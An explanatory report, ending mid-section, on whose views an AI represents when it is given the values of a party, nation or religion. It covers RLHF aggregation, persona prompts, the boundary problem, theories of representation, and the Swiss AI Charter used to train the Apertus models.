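# Whose views an AI represents when it is given the values of a nation, party or other group

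## What does it mean to give an AI a group's values?

Value alignment means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Researchers often mean the values of either humanity as a whole or the individual user. Developers and governments sometimes want an AI that instead holds the values of a particular group, such as a nation, a party or a religion. To build one, somebody has to supply a value specification, which is the material that specifies which values the system should act on. It can be a page of principles, a short instruction typed in before a conversation, or a large file of human ratings.

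Naming a group does not fully determine which values an AI should be given. Suppose a party's head office orders a chatbot that answers questions "as the party would". The party has a programme, a leadership, members of parliament, dues-paying members and a much larger number of voters, and their positions differ on many questions. The developer still has to choose which of them the chatbot should follow.

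A real chatbot close to this one is wahl.chat, which five German researchers at Cambridge released for undecided voters shortly before the German federal election of February 2025. In *German AI chatbot seeks to make it easier for voters to decide*, Huber (2025) interviewed one of them about how it works. A user selects a party, asks what it would do about education, say, and gets an answer based on the party's election programme. The chatbot only reports party positions rather than acting on them, but its developers still had to decide where to look for those positions.

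A party's position can appear different depending on the source used. In *A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot wahl.chat where each of five parties stood on 38 policy statements. They compared its replies with the parties' official answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a public questionnaire that matches voters with parties. The two differed in 25% of cases. Usually one answer was neutral and the other was not, but in 5.53% of cases wahl.chat gave the opposite of the party's answer. For example, the liberal FDP agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but wahl.chat inferred from the party's support for climate-friendly technology that it could oppose this.

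Some of this is plain error, since a party can like modern heating and still want gas boilers to stay legal. Another case is harder to blame on careless reading. When asked whether the right-wing AfD supports automated facial recognition at railway stations, the chatbot answered no, because the party wants to limit surveillance. When the wording changed slightly, it answered yes, because the party wants the police to have modern search technology. A party can easily want both, in which case its general commitments do not show how it would trade them off, and nobody in this comparison had asked its members.

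### From specification to behaviour

A specification can reach an AI's behaviour by three routes, and developers often combine them.

One way to give an AI a group's values is to write principles down and train the AI on them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. Claude uses the constitution to write conversations in which the principles matter and answers that fit them, and to rank possible answers. Anthropic can then train later versions of Claude on the results. The method grew out of Constitutional AI, a technique the company first used to train Claude models in 2023. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document, which the company trains its models to follow and evaluates them against. By March 2026, dozens of OpenAI employees had contributed text to it, and members of the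 public had sent in comments. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on its constitution.

Neither company presents its document as the values of a particular nation or party, but the same technique can be used with a document that does state a group's values. The Swiss AI Charter is an attempt to write such principles for one country.

Principles are hard to write out in full, and people recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes advantage of this. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, including answers that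 no rater ever saw. The usual formula for linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A's score is one point higher, it predicts that A wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

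The method treats a real conflict of values as noise around one shared opinion, which worries Halpern and colleagues. If 600 of 1,000 raters sincerely prefer answer A and the other 400 sincerely prefer answer B, the formula gives A a lead of about 0.41 points. It would give A the same lead if all 1,000 agreed that A was better but each chose B by mistake 40% of the time.

Training can then widen the gap. Say the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer. If the penalty for drifting from that starting point has a weight of 1, the optimal model gives answer A 60% of the time, which matches the raters. If the weight is 0.1, it gives answer A 98% of the time. The model then rarely gives the answer the 400 preferred, although nobody decided to leave their view out.

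The method that takes the least work is a persona prompt, an instruction telling a language model to answer as a member of some group. It requires no additional training. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) uses about the simplest form possible, "You are a/n [identity]", with eleven identities that include a chief financial officer and an advocate for an environmental organisation. Because the prompt contains so little, most of the persona's content has to come from what the model learned about such people in training.

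Longer prompts add more detail, and the choice of detail matters. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the prompt gives the model the values and viewpoints "typically associated with" a party. It does not specify who associates them with the party, and the party's members, its opponents and newspapers might well give different answers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), the persona labelled "democrat" begins "You are a progressive Democrat who holds strong liberal values". That is reasonable in a laboratory study that needs a sharp contrast with a Republican persona, but as a specification for Democrats in general it would leave out moderates. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even simple partisan personas push a model's answers apart, and there is separate evidence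 that models exaggerate what parties believe.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Whichever of these routes is used, somebody has decided whose values go in, perhaps without noticing. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides that decision into three parts. Baum was writing about AI that follows the views of society as a whole, but the division fits a party or a nation just as well.

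*Standing* is the choice of whose views to include. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from the people inside it. They may prefer to go fast, but the people who live with the pollution get no say. For the party chatbot, the choice might be between paying members and everyone who votes for the party.

*Measurement* is the choice of how to find out what those people value. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. Data from her driving would suggest that she wants her car to go fast, while her answers to a questionnaire would suggest that she wants it to save energy, and either could be taken as her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses against present ones. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future worth more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Baum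 attributes much of that range to differences in method.

*Aggregation* is the choice of how to combine individual views into one. One vote per person is an obvious option, but a designer might also want to count how strongly people feel. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that a strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak one held by 60%. In a party, such a rule would give more weight to committed members, who hold its distinctive positions most strongly and act on them most. A system can also give active people more weight by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from whoever talked to it, so the people who talked to it most had the most influence. Baum blames its notorious vulgarity on this "vocal minority" and thinks an equal say for each person might have worked better. Baum gives no figures for the size of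 this minority, so the example doesn't measure how strong the effect was.

Baum argues that the designers cannot hand these choices to society or to the AI. A process for settling standing, measurement and aggregation needs some initial setting of all three before it can start. For example, a party could let its members vote on who counts as a member, but somebody must first decide who takes part in that vote. Similarly, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

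Making an AI more intelligent does not remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Baum replies that a designer would still have to choose whether these idealised people reflect alone or together, for how long, and how to handle any remaining contradictions. OpenAI similarly says of its own document that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

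RLHF combines people's preferences by a particular rule, even when its designers don't think of themselves as choosing one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that the method largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile those preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers exactly as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, does. Here, the Borda count scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. It tends to reward answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable and to mark down divisive ones. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict. This seemingly routine data cleaning changes the voting rule, because a 51% win then counts for as much as a 99% win. *Aggregation Problems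 in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views only relocates the designers' moral commitments, often opaquely.

Seth Baum concludes that all this weakens the case for basing an AI on collective views. That seems too strong for a named group. The argument shows that designers must choose, but some choices are easier to defend than others. A party usually has statutes that define membership and set out how its congress votes, so a designer who follows them has less to invent. A nation has electoral law to follow, though a religion may have no comparable rules.

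Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that a defensible choice of values for an AI rests on principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about values. Gabriel rejects the goal of discovering the true moral theory and programming it in, because people hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, and even someone who had found the truth could not expect to persuade everyone else. The paper considers three ways to find fair principles. The first is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons, as many do with human rights. The second, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would agree to if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. The third is to combine individual views or hold a vote, though Gabriel, citing Baum, accepts that such procedures seem unable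 to settle the deeper questions of whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

Gabriel writes about whole societies and the world, and some of this changes when the group is a party. People join parties voluntarily, so they might reasonably accept that the leadership speaks for them on matters they would never leave to a government. But members of a small group can still disagree, and Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that even a single community may lack consensus.

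Gabriel also warns that a society can broadly support oppressive practices, and that an AI that perfectly represented its national values would support them too. Whether a specification represents a group is a separate question from whether the group's values are good. The rest of this report is about representation.

### An invented party

Real groups are messy, so it helps to consider two imaginary rival parties, each with 1,000 members whose views are all known. Each member has a position on one policy, from 1 (completely against) to 7 (completely in favour).

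| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the party | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Members of the rival party | 90 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 3.19 |

The party's median, the position of its middle member, is 5. In this example, only members' views count, and they are measured perfectly. Designers could still place "the party's view" at different points on the scale, depending on what they take the phrase to mean. One might use the average member's position, another the official line, and a third whatever sets the party apart from its rival.

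The last of these readings depends on the distinction between typical and distinctive views. A view is *typical* of a group if it is common within it, and *distinctive* if it is much more common there than in some comparison group, even if few members share it. For example, nearly everyone in a congregation might think parents should be kind to their children, while a tenth keep a strict weekly fast that nobody outside observes. The belief about kindness is typical but doesn't distinguish the congregation from its neighbours, whereas the fast is distinctive even though most members don't keep it. Someone who asks for "the values of the congregation" could mean either kind of view, and an AI that insisted on fasting would represent only the members who fast.

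Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the developer promised. In this report, *capture* means that a specification gives some members more weight than its declared standard of representation allows. If the party announces a chatbot that gives the leadership's line, and it does, there is no capture, even if the members are unhappy. If the party announces a chatbot that represents all members equally, but its answers follow the 100 people at position 7, the specification is captured. A badly worded persona prompt could cause this without anyone intending it. If the developer promised only "the party's values", there is no standard to check the result against.

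## Who belongs to the group, and who may speak for it?

To show that a specification gives some members too much weight, we first have to say who the members are. Even for a well-organised party, there are several possible answers. The invented party's 1,000 members have an average position of 4.9 on the policy, where 4 is neutral. Suppose that another 3,000 people vote for the party without joining it, and that their average is 4. The average for members and voters together is then about 4.2. Including another 2,000 people who lean towards the party but didn't vote at the last election, with an average of 3.5, lowers the figure to just under 4. Widening the definition of the party has moved its average from mild support to roughly neutral, without anyone changing their mind.

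Nations have the same difficulty. "Swiss values" could mean the values of Swiss citizens, of everyone who lives in Switzerland, or of citizens wherever they live. Foreign residents live under Swiss law, while a citizen who emigrated thirty years ago mostly doesn't. A nation's values may also depend on whether children are counted. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and that leaving children out could bias an AI's values because young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people.

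A religion's members might be everyone baptised, everyone who attends services, everyone who professes the faith, or only the clergy who teach it. A group may have its own membership rule, but sometimes people dispute that rule. Shachar (1998), in *Group Identity and Women's Rights in Family Law*, describes a case from the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American tribe in New Mexico. Julia Martinez, a member, married a man from outside the tribe in 1941. Their daughter Audrey grew up on the reservation, spoke the tribe's language and took part in its life. The tribe counted the children of men who married outsiders as members, but not the children of women who did, so Audrey was not a member. Mother and daughter sued, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. An AI would include Audrey's views if it were built on the views of people raised in the culture, but not if it were built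 on those of enrolled members.

### The boundary problem

A vote cannot settle who belongs to the group, because somebody must first choose the voters. Baum makes this point about standing in AI design, and political theorists call it the boundary problem. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, explains that letting a second democratic body choose the voters raises the same problem, because somebody must then choose that body's members, and so on without end.

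*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum there, or in the United Kingdom as a whole, would presumably have supported keeping the present borders. An Irish nationalist would not accept either result, because they object to those borders. The nationalist and the unionist could both be committed democrats, and counting the votes more carefully would not resolve their disagreement.

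The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries. Arrhenius disagrees, arguing that voting is a practical method people adopt because of some ideal, such as fairness or welfare. Voting was never meant to determine who the voters are, but the ideal behind it can guide that choice. Arrhenius's preferred ideal is that people whom a decision relevantly affects should have some influence over it. Under this principle, Icelanders should have no say in the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they should have some say in whether the teachers there use hair spray if it destroys the ozone layer. Whelan objected that this principle would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius accepts that nobody could run a country that way, but thinks we can still use the ideal to judge which workable arrangements come closer to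 it.

Miller doubts that being affected by a decision is enough to entitle someone to a say in it. Job applicants have a lot at stake in a hiring decision, yet nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. The committee owes them fair consideration rather than a vote. Miller finds it more plausible to include the people who must live under a body's enforced decisions, because having a say gives them some protection against domination. But this test is sometimes too narrow. A residents' association that decides to plant trees and repaint buildings coerces nobody, but Miller thinks the people who live there should surely be able to take part.

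These principles help somewhat with an AI that exercises power. If a government used an AI with "national values" to decide benefit claims, Miller's argument would favour counting foreign residents who are subject to its decisions. The principles help much less with a party chatbot, because it coerces nobody and the people it affects include supporters of the rival party, who shouldn't help decide what the chatbot's party believes. *Who Should Decide* separates who makes a decision from what the decision-makers should take into account. So a party might give outsiders no say over its chatbot's values and still owe them honest answers.

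Miller also argues that theorists have concentrated too much on who takes part, and should also ask where and to whom the decisions apply and which issues the body may decide. Oxford City Council decides about rubbish collection but not health services, and that doesn't obviously make it undemocratic. A church might build an AI on the views of its clergy, offer it to all believers and let them ask about anything from liturgy to contraception. If that seems unfair, the church could consult lay believers too, restrict the tool to clergy, or limit it to liturgy, where lay believers may be happy to defer. A developer who can't justify its choice of whose views to include may still be able to justify a product with fewer users or topics.

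### What it takes to speak for people

Settling the list still leaves open what it takes to represent the people on it. The most influential account is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out the four views of representation that Pitkin identifies and the test for each.

On the formalistic view, a representative must have gained the position properly, and the people represented must be able to hold them to account. On the descriptive view, a good representative resembles the people represented. On the symbolic view, those people must accept the representative as standing for them. On the substantive view, the representative must advance their interests.

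A party chatbot could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The party congress might approve a chatbot whose answers few members share. A chatbot that closely resembled the invented party's members would take position 7 in one answer out of ten, which would confuse people who expected it to speak for the party. Pitkin thought that some disputes about representation arise because people apply the standard for one view of representation to another. A developer and a critic could have this kind of dispute if the developer cited the congress's approval and the critic cited a survey.

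Someone who wants an AI to serve a group's members has to choose whether it should act as their delegate or their trustee. A delegate does what the members say they want, while a trustee uses independent judgement, as Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol he would in parliament. An AI that acts on members' ratings is closer to a delegate, and one that works out what members would want if they had thought about it is closer to a trustee.

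In *The Representative Claim*, Saward (2006) objects that Pitkin takes the represented people as given. He argues that representing a group always involves making a claim about what the group is like. In such a claim, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent. With a party chatbot, the developer is the maker, the chatbot is the subject and the voters who use it are the audience. The object is the developer's picture of the party's values, and the referent is the actual party with its 1,000 members. Saward compares the object to a portrait, such as a Rembrandt self-portrait, which depicts Rembrandt but is not Rembrandt himself.

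Claims of this kind can fail. In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, presented the public as deeply worried about immigration, but in Saward's reading the vote did not bear this out. People can also answer back: "who are you to tell me what I want?" But a claim can silence the people it describes. Writing long before anyone could create a party spokesperson by typing one sentence into a language model, Saward warned that claims can become weapons for "elite minorities with privileged access to technologies and institutions of claim-making".

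According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, Wendy Salkin argues that someone can also become a group's informal representative simply because an audience treats them as one, for instance by relying on their word about what the group wants. The representative need not know about this or agree to it, and nobody in the group has to authorise them. Salkin is writing about human spokespeople, but much the same seems to happen when users ask a model what Catholics think and then trust its answer.

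Saward's view could make misrepresentation hard to define, because if members' values came entirely from claims about them, no such claim could be wrong. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* reports Thomas Fossen's more moderate position that the people represented can exist beforehand and still change through being represented. On this view, capture is still possible, because the members of the invented party have positions before the chatbot appears, even if some of them later move towards whatever it tells them the party believes.

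In the later work *Making Representations*, Saward suggests that a claim to speak for a group gains some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Deciding which constituency is appropriate raises the boundary problem again. But Saward gives plainer advice in *What's going on in representation* that a developer can act on, which is to ask what the people spoken for think of the claim and whether they have a chance to reply.

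### Counting every member equally

The simplest standard gives each member the same weight. Its advantage is that nobody has to rank them. Any other standard requires someone to decide who is a better Catholic or a truer social democrat, and the people most eager to decide that are usually on one side of the argument themselves.

*Five to Four* (2014), an article about why courts decide by bare majority, lists three usual defences of majority decision in a democracy: it is efficient, it tends to find the best answer, and it respects people as political equals. The third seems the strongest for a group's values, because when two members disagree about what their party stands for, neither has the authority to declare the other's opinion worth less. Miller's point about domination strengthens this defence where the AI has power over members, because a member without a say has less protection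 against the rest.

Equal weight is also easy to check, because anyone with the membership list and an honest survey can work out the members' average view and compare it with what the AI does.

The obvious objection to giving every member equal weight is that membership can mean very little. A man whose parents had him baptised and who has not been to church since counts as much as a nun. A supporter of equal weight can reply that the church should change its membership list, but then the dispute is again about who counts as a member. If the church removes everyone who rarely attends, it gives committed members more weight before anyone's views are counted.

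### Giving committed members more weight

*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of them have mild preferences, but Mr Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Many people would say he should have his way, because the others would give up little and he would resent any other choice.

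Kendall and Carey quote the political scientist Robert Dahl on a larger, political version of this case, in which a bare majority slightly prefers one policy and a minority almost as large strongly prefers another. Dahl thought that probably nobody would want the majority to win every time. They also quote Henry Mayo, who granted that letting the lukewarm half of a population overrule the passionate half seems to offend "elemental fair play", but thought such cases would hardly ever arise.

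If preferences simply add up, a minority of 300 outweighs a majority of 700 when its members care, on average, more than two and a third times as much. Yudkowsky's 10% of humanity would have to care more than six times as much to outweigh an opposing 60%.

In the invented party, a designer might treat distance from the neutral point, position 4, as strength of feeling and weight members by it. Members at position 7 then get a weight of 3, those at 6 get 2, those at 3 and 5 get 1, and the 300 at position 4 get 0. This weighting raises the average from 4.9 to 5.7 and the median from 5 to 6. The 100 members at position 7, a tenth of the party, now hold 27% of the weight.

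Another reason to favour committed members is that they often know the tradition better. Someone who has attended twenty party congresses can explain why the party holds its positions, and can make a reasonable guess about its view on a question it has never discussed. The moral graph, a recent design that looks for the values people judge to be wiser, draws on a similar idea. Committed members may also bear more of the burden. In the congregation where a tenth of the members keep a strict weekly fast, only those members would go hungry for longer if its AI recommended extending the fast.

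Each of these reasons supports less than it appears to. Someone who knows what a party has said for twenty years can describe its history reliably, but that knowledge doesn't show what the other members value now. The hardship of fasting is a good reason to listen to people who fast when the subject is fasting, but not to give their views extra weight on how the congregation spends its money.

Strength of feeling is a different problem because nobody has a good way to measure it. Distance from the neutral point is a poor substitute, since a member at position 3 may care passionately and a member at 7 may have ticked the last box without much thought. Kendall and Carey doubt that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure anything a political system could use. They also object to treating everything people do as a preference. A man may want above all to walk out on his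 family but go home out of duty. Similarly, a believer may dislike fasting but never miss a fast, and a system that measured desire would give that believer little weight. Members also have a reason to exaggerate once they learn that strong feelings count for more.

According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes on *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could deal with the case of an apathetic majority and an intense minority. Neither judicial review nor giving every American state the same number of senators was a solution. Equal Senate seats help people in small states whether or not they feel strongly about anything. Similarly, an AI that learns from whoever sends the most feedback will favour members with free time, which some of the most devoted members may lack.

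Kendall and Carey think a political system must take account of how intense people's preferences are, or it will win less cooperation than it could. But they reject the idea that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". They think a well-designed system can at most let people correctly anticipate how others will react. That suits a legislature, where members talk and make deals, but not a set of ratings that 1,000 people filled in separately. Weighting those ratings by strength of feeling would therefore copy only part of what Kendall and Carey had in mind.

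### Letting the group's institutions decide

By one standard, a group's values are what its recognised bodies or texts declare them to be, and its members' private opinions are a separate subject. For example, a poll showing that most Catholics disagree with the Church's teaching on divorce would not change that teaching.

Phillips (2011), in *Cultural skepticism and 'group representation'*, supports quotas for women in politics but denies that quotas give women representation as a group. Phillips argues that a group is represented, strictly speaking, only if it has constituted itself as a group and then chosen its own representatives. Otherwise there are just individuals who share a characteristic, as people over six feet tall do. A party with statutes and an elected congress meets that condition, but a sample of people who tell a pollster they lean towards the party does not.

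Another argument is based on self-government. Shachar describes a strong form of multiculturalism, associated with the philosopher James Tully, which would let religious, ethnic and tribal groups govern their members by their own customs and free them from "an alien form of rule". A supporter might be alarmed if a foreign technology company polled a tribe's members, averaged the results and announced that the tribe's values differed from what its council had said. The company would be choosing how the tribe decides what its values are, which is one of the choices a self-governing group most needs to make for itself.

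Institutions also give people a chance to change their minds. Delegates at a congress hear objections and have to agree on a text that fits the party's other commitments. Survey respondents answer alone, often about something they have not considered.

However, Shachar notes that a group's "essential traditions" are never completely fixed, and that what counts as essential at a given time depends on which norms its recognised interpreters emphasise. An AI that follows a group's doctrinal texts will therefore, in practice, follow the people who interpret them. Phillips's condition also excludes many of those who claim to speak for a group, such as clergy whom believers did not choose and community leaders whom only the government consults.

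### Members who disagree with their own group

These standards are easiest to compare when a member is in conflict with the group. Shachar calls the central difficulty the "paradox of multicultural vulnerability". When a state gives a minority more control over its own affairs in order to treat it fairly, it exposes some of the minority's weaker members to unfair treatment from within. These members may benefit from membership, but they bear more than their share of the burden of preserving the group's way of life. *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2015) adds that this uneven burden creates inequalities of power among the members.

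Shachar separates two kinds of harm. If a tribe gains control over its economic development and opens a casino, compulsive gamblers may suffer, but the decision doesn't single them out as part of the tribe's identity. In family law, the rules themselves may give women less. In India, a 73-year-old Muslim woman called Shah Bano sought maintenance from the husband who had thrown her out after 43 years of marriage and later divorced her. The Supreme Court ruled in her favour. People debated the case as a conflict between the Hindu majority and the Muslim minority, and in 1986 parliament responded with a law that took away Muslim women's right to claim such payments under state law, so respecting "Muslim values" meant siding with some Muslims against others.

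An AI given the group's official values could repeat this pattern. If a government asked for a family-advice chatbot with the values of a religious minority, and the developer took those values from the minority's leaders, a woman in Shah Bano's position might hear that she was owed nothing. The institutional standard handles this case worst, because it registers her objection only if the leaders choose to. Its defenders can point to the right to leave, which the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks makes non-intervention acceptable. Leaving a party is easy, but leaving a tribe or a religion can mean losing one's family. Departures also change the group that remains. If the 100 members at position 3 resigned from the invented party, its average would rise from 4.9 to 5.1, and the party would look more united in the next survey.

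Equal weight does better, though it doesn't guarantee much. Audrey Martinez would get no weight, because she was never on the list. Dissenters who are on the list may still lose, and Miller warns that including a minority can backfire if the majority hardens its position in response. But the dissenters' views would at least appear in the results, so an AI could report, for example, that 30% of members disagreed with a rule.

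Weighting members by commitment can give opposite results, depending on whether commitment means how strongly members feel and how much they have suffered, or how firmly they hold the group's distinctive positions. Julia Martinez cared enough to take her own tribe to the Supreme Court over a rule that had badly hurt her and her daughter. She would get more weight than most members under the first meaning and less under the second. People who argue for giving committed members more weight often start from how much those members care but end up favoring those who agree with the group's traditional line. A designer who wanted to count strength of feeling would have to count it in dissenters too.

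A designer could instead guarantee certain subgroups a share of the weight. According to Phillips, once one group qualifies, others come forward with similar claims. French campaigners for equal numbers of male and female candidates tried to prevent this by arguing that women were half of the sovereign people, not a group. The philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed general tests of oppression, but they covered nearly everyone in America except rich, heterosexual white men. Phillips still favours guarantees for subgroups, because treating people only as individuals leaves existing inequalities in place, but is wary of assuming that women, or any other subgroup, share a single interest that someone can represent.

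Outsiders who want to protect dissenters should also be careful. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, argues that feminist critics of group autonomy wrongly refuse to distinguish oppressed groups from others. Reducing the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage in Israel, where Jews are the majority, differs from doing the same to an oppressed minority, which may have good reason to distrust the state. In an interview, Phillips, Byrne and colleagues discuss both the pressure that some community leaders put on women to stay in abusive marriages and the misuse of women's rights to stereotype minorities. A developer who "corrects" a minority's values in the name of its women, without asking them, would be making another representative claim.

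### What each standard would call capture

Suppose the invented party's leaders are nervous about an election, and its congress adopts position 4 as the official line, in accordance with the party's statutes. The party's declared policy is then 4, while the median of its members is 5, or 6 if members are weighted by their distance from neutral.

If the party promised equal weight, a chatbot is captured whether it answers 6 because its developer listened mostly to enthusiasts or 4 because the leadership wrote the prompt. The leaders are more moderate than the members, but capture depends on whether some people have too much weight, not on how moderate they are.

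If the party promised to weight members' views by how much they care, using a plain average would break that promise by giving indifferent members too much weight. Giving weight to something that only resembles caring, such as free time, a loud voice or a willingness to exaggerate, would also be capture. Surveys of party activists can help show how far active members differ from the rest, but not how much quiet members care.

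If the party promised its official line, only the congress's decision should count. A developer who polls the members and sets the chatbot to 5 lets the respondents overrule the congress, however representative they are. If a faction broke the statutes to control the congress, it would also gain illegitimate control of the chatbot, even if the developer copied the resulting text faithfully. But if the faction won its votes properly, the result is the official line, and members who dislike it have to win the next congress or leave.

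A chatbot that answers 7 fits none of the three promises. The 100 members who hold that position might still argue that 7 is what the party really stands for, but they would need a fourth standard, under which a group's values are whatever most distinguishes it from its rivals.

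## What do builders use as a stand-in for a group's values?

The invented party is easy to represent because we know every member's position. Developers rarely know that about a real group, so they use a proxy, something written or measurable that stands in for the group's values. The election programmes behind wahl.chat are one example. For whole nations, builders and officials have used a charter inspired by a constitution, a ruling party's doctrine, a government's definition of neutrality and averages from international surveys. These proxies are all convenient, usually because somebody else has already done the work or because the proxy has official authority, but they give some members more say than others.

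### A charter for a Swiss model

In September 2025, the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of language models whose training data and methods are public. For most questions, the team used an existing reward model to teach Apertus what a good answer looks like. For moral and political questions, it used the Swiss AI Charter instead, because people's preferences about AI answers differ between countries and ready-made reward models don't account for this (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

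The charter has eleven articles and is just over two pages long. The team wrote it, drawing on what it regarded as Switzerland's constitutional values, such as neutrality, consensus and federalism. Much of it would suit a chatbot in any country. Under Articles 1 and 2, the AI should give clear, accurate answers, and under Article 11 it should be honest about being an AI. Article 7, on collective decisions, is the most recognisably Swiss. It favours consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, local solutions over central ones and careful steps over radical change.

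Anyone who starts from a constitution still has to choose which parts to use. The Swiss constitution has banned the building of minarets since 2009, when 57.5% of voters approved the ban. The charter has no such ban, and under clause 3.1 the AI should avoid favoring one culture over another. That clause is the drafters' reading of the Swiss tradition, whereas voters put the ban into the constitution, though many readers will prefer the clause. The charter's clause on careful steps is also a better fit for people who are content with the status quo than for campaigners for sweeping reform.

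### Asking 163 residents

After writing the charter, the team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and through a laboratory at ETH Zurich. Each respondent read the charter's eleven articles in random order and said whether AI chatbots should follow them. The table gives the results in percent. The last column leaves out the neutral answers.

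| Article | Always / definitely | Usually / probably | Neutral or unsure | No (both kinds) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Response quality | 75.2 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 87.1 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 99.4 |
| 3. Respectful communication | 70.3 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 95.4 |
| 4. Preventing harm | 91.3 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 5. Resolving value conflicts | 67.6 | 24.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 97.5 |
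| 6. Professional boundaries | 61.8 | 26.3 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 92.6 |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 61.0 | 26.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 94.9 |
| 8. Autonomy and personal boundaries | 72.6 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 96.4 |
| 9. Long-term orientation | 59.5 | 26.5 | 9.7 | 4.3 | 93.6 |
| 10. Human agency | 70.2 | 21.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 96.7 |
| 11. AI identity and limits | 66.1 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 3.3 | 95.8 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, although the eleven figures in the last column average 96.4%. When neutral answers are included in the total, about 91% of answers were favourable. The researchers conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values".

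The survey does make it unlikely that most of the country would reject any of these articles. If a fifth of residents opposed one, a random sample of 163 would contain about 33 opponents, and no article had more than about a dozen. (The exact sample size is unclear, because the published percentages move in steps of about half a point, which would fit about 185 respondents better than 163.)

But the sample was not random. People who sign up for paid online studies or a university laboratory probably differ from those who don't, for instance in age, education and comfort with technology. The sample is also too small to show much about minorities within Switzerland. About 60,000 people speak Romansh, the fourth national language, so even a proportional sample of 163 would include only about one of them.

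The questions were also easy to agree with. Each article contains between three and nine clauses, and a respondent who liked eight of them and disliked the ninth would probably still have said yes. Respondents also never had to choose between conflicting clauses. For example, a terminally ill user might ask about assisted suicide, which Swiss law permits if the helper has no selfish motive. Under clause 8.1, the AI should respect autonomy and avoid paternalism, but under clause 4.4, it should direct people who show signs of self-harm to professional help. The survey does not show which clause Swiss residents would put first, though a Swiss model might need to differ from an American one on this kind of question.

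The team would have needed a comparison group to show that the values are distinctively Swiss as well as shared among the Swiss. If 97% of Austrians or Brazilians also think chatbots should use verified facts, that article is typical of Switzerland but not distinctive of it. The results suggest that the most widely supported articles may not be distinctive. When respondents ranked the articles by importance in a second task, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin, while Article 7, the most Swiss of them, was among the lowest. Article 7 also had the second-smallest share of people who thought chatbots should always follow it, after Article 9.

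### How the charter reached the model

The charter affected Apertus mainly through a judge, a second language model that scored possible answers. The team used Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the judge.

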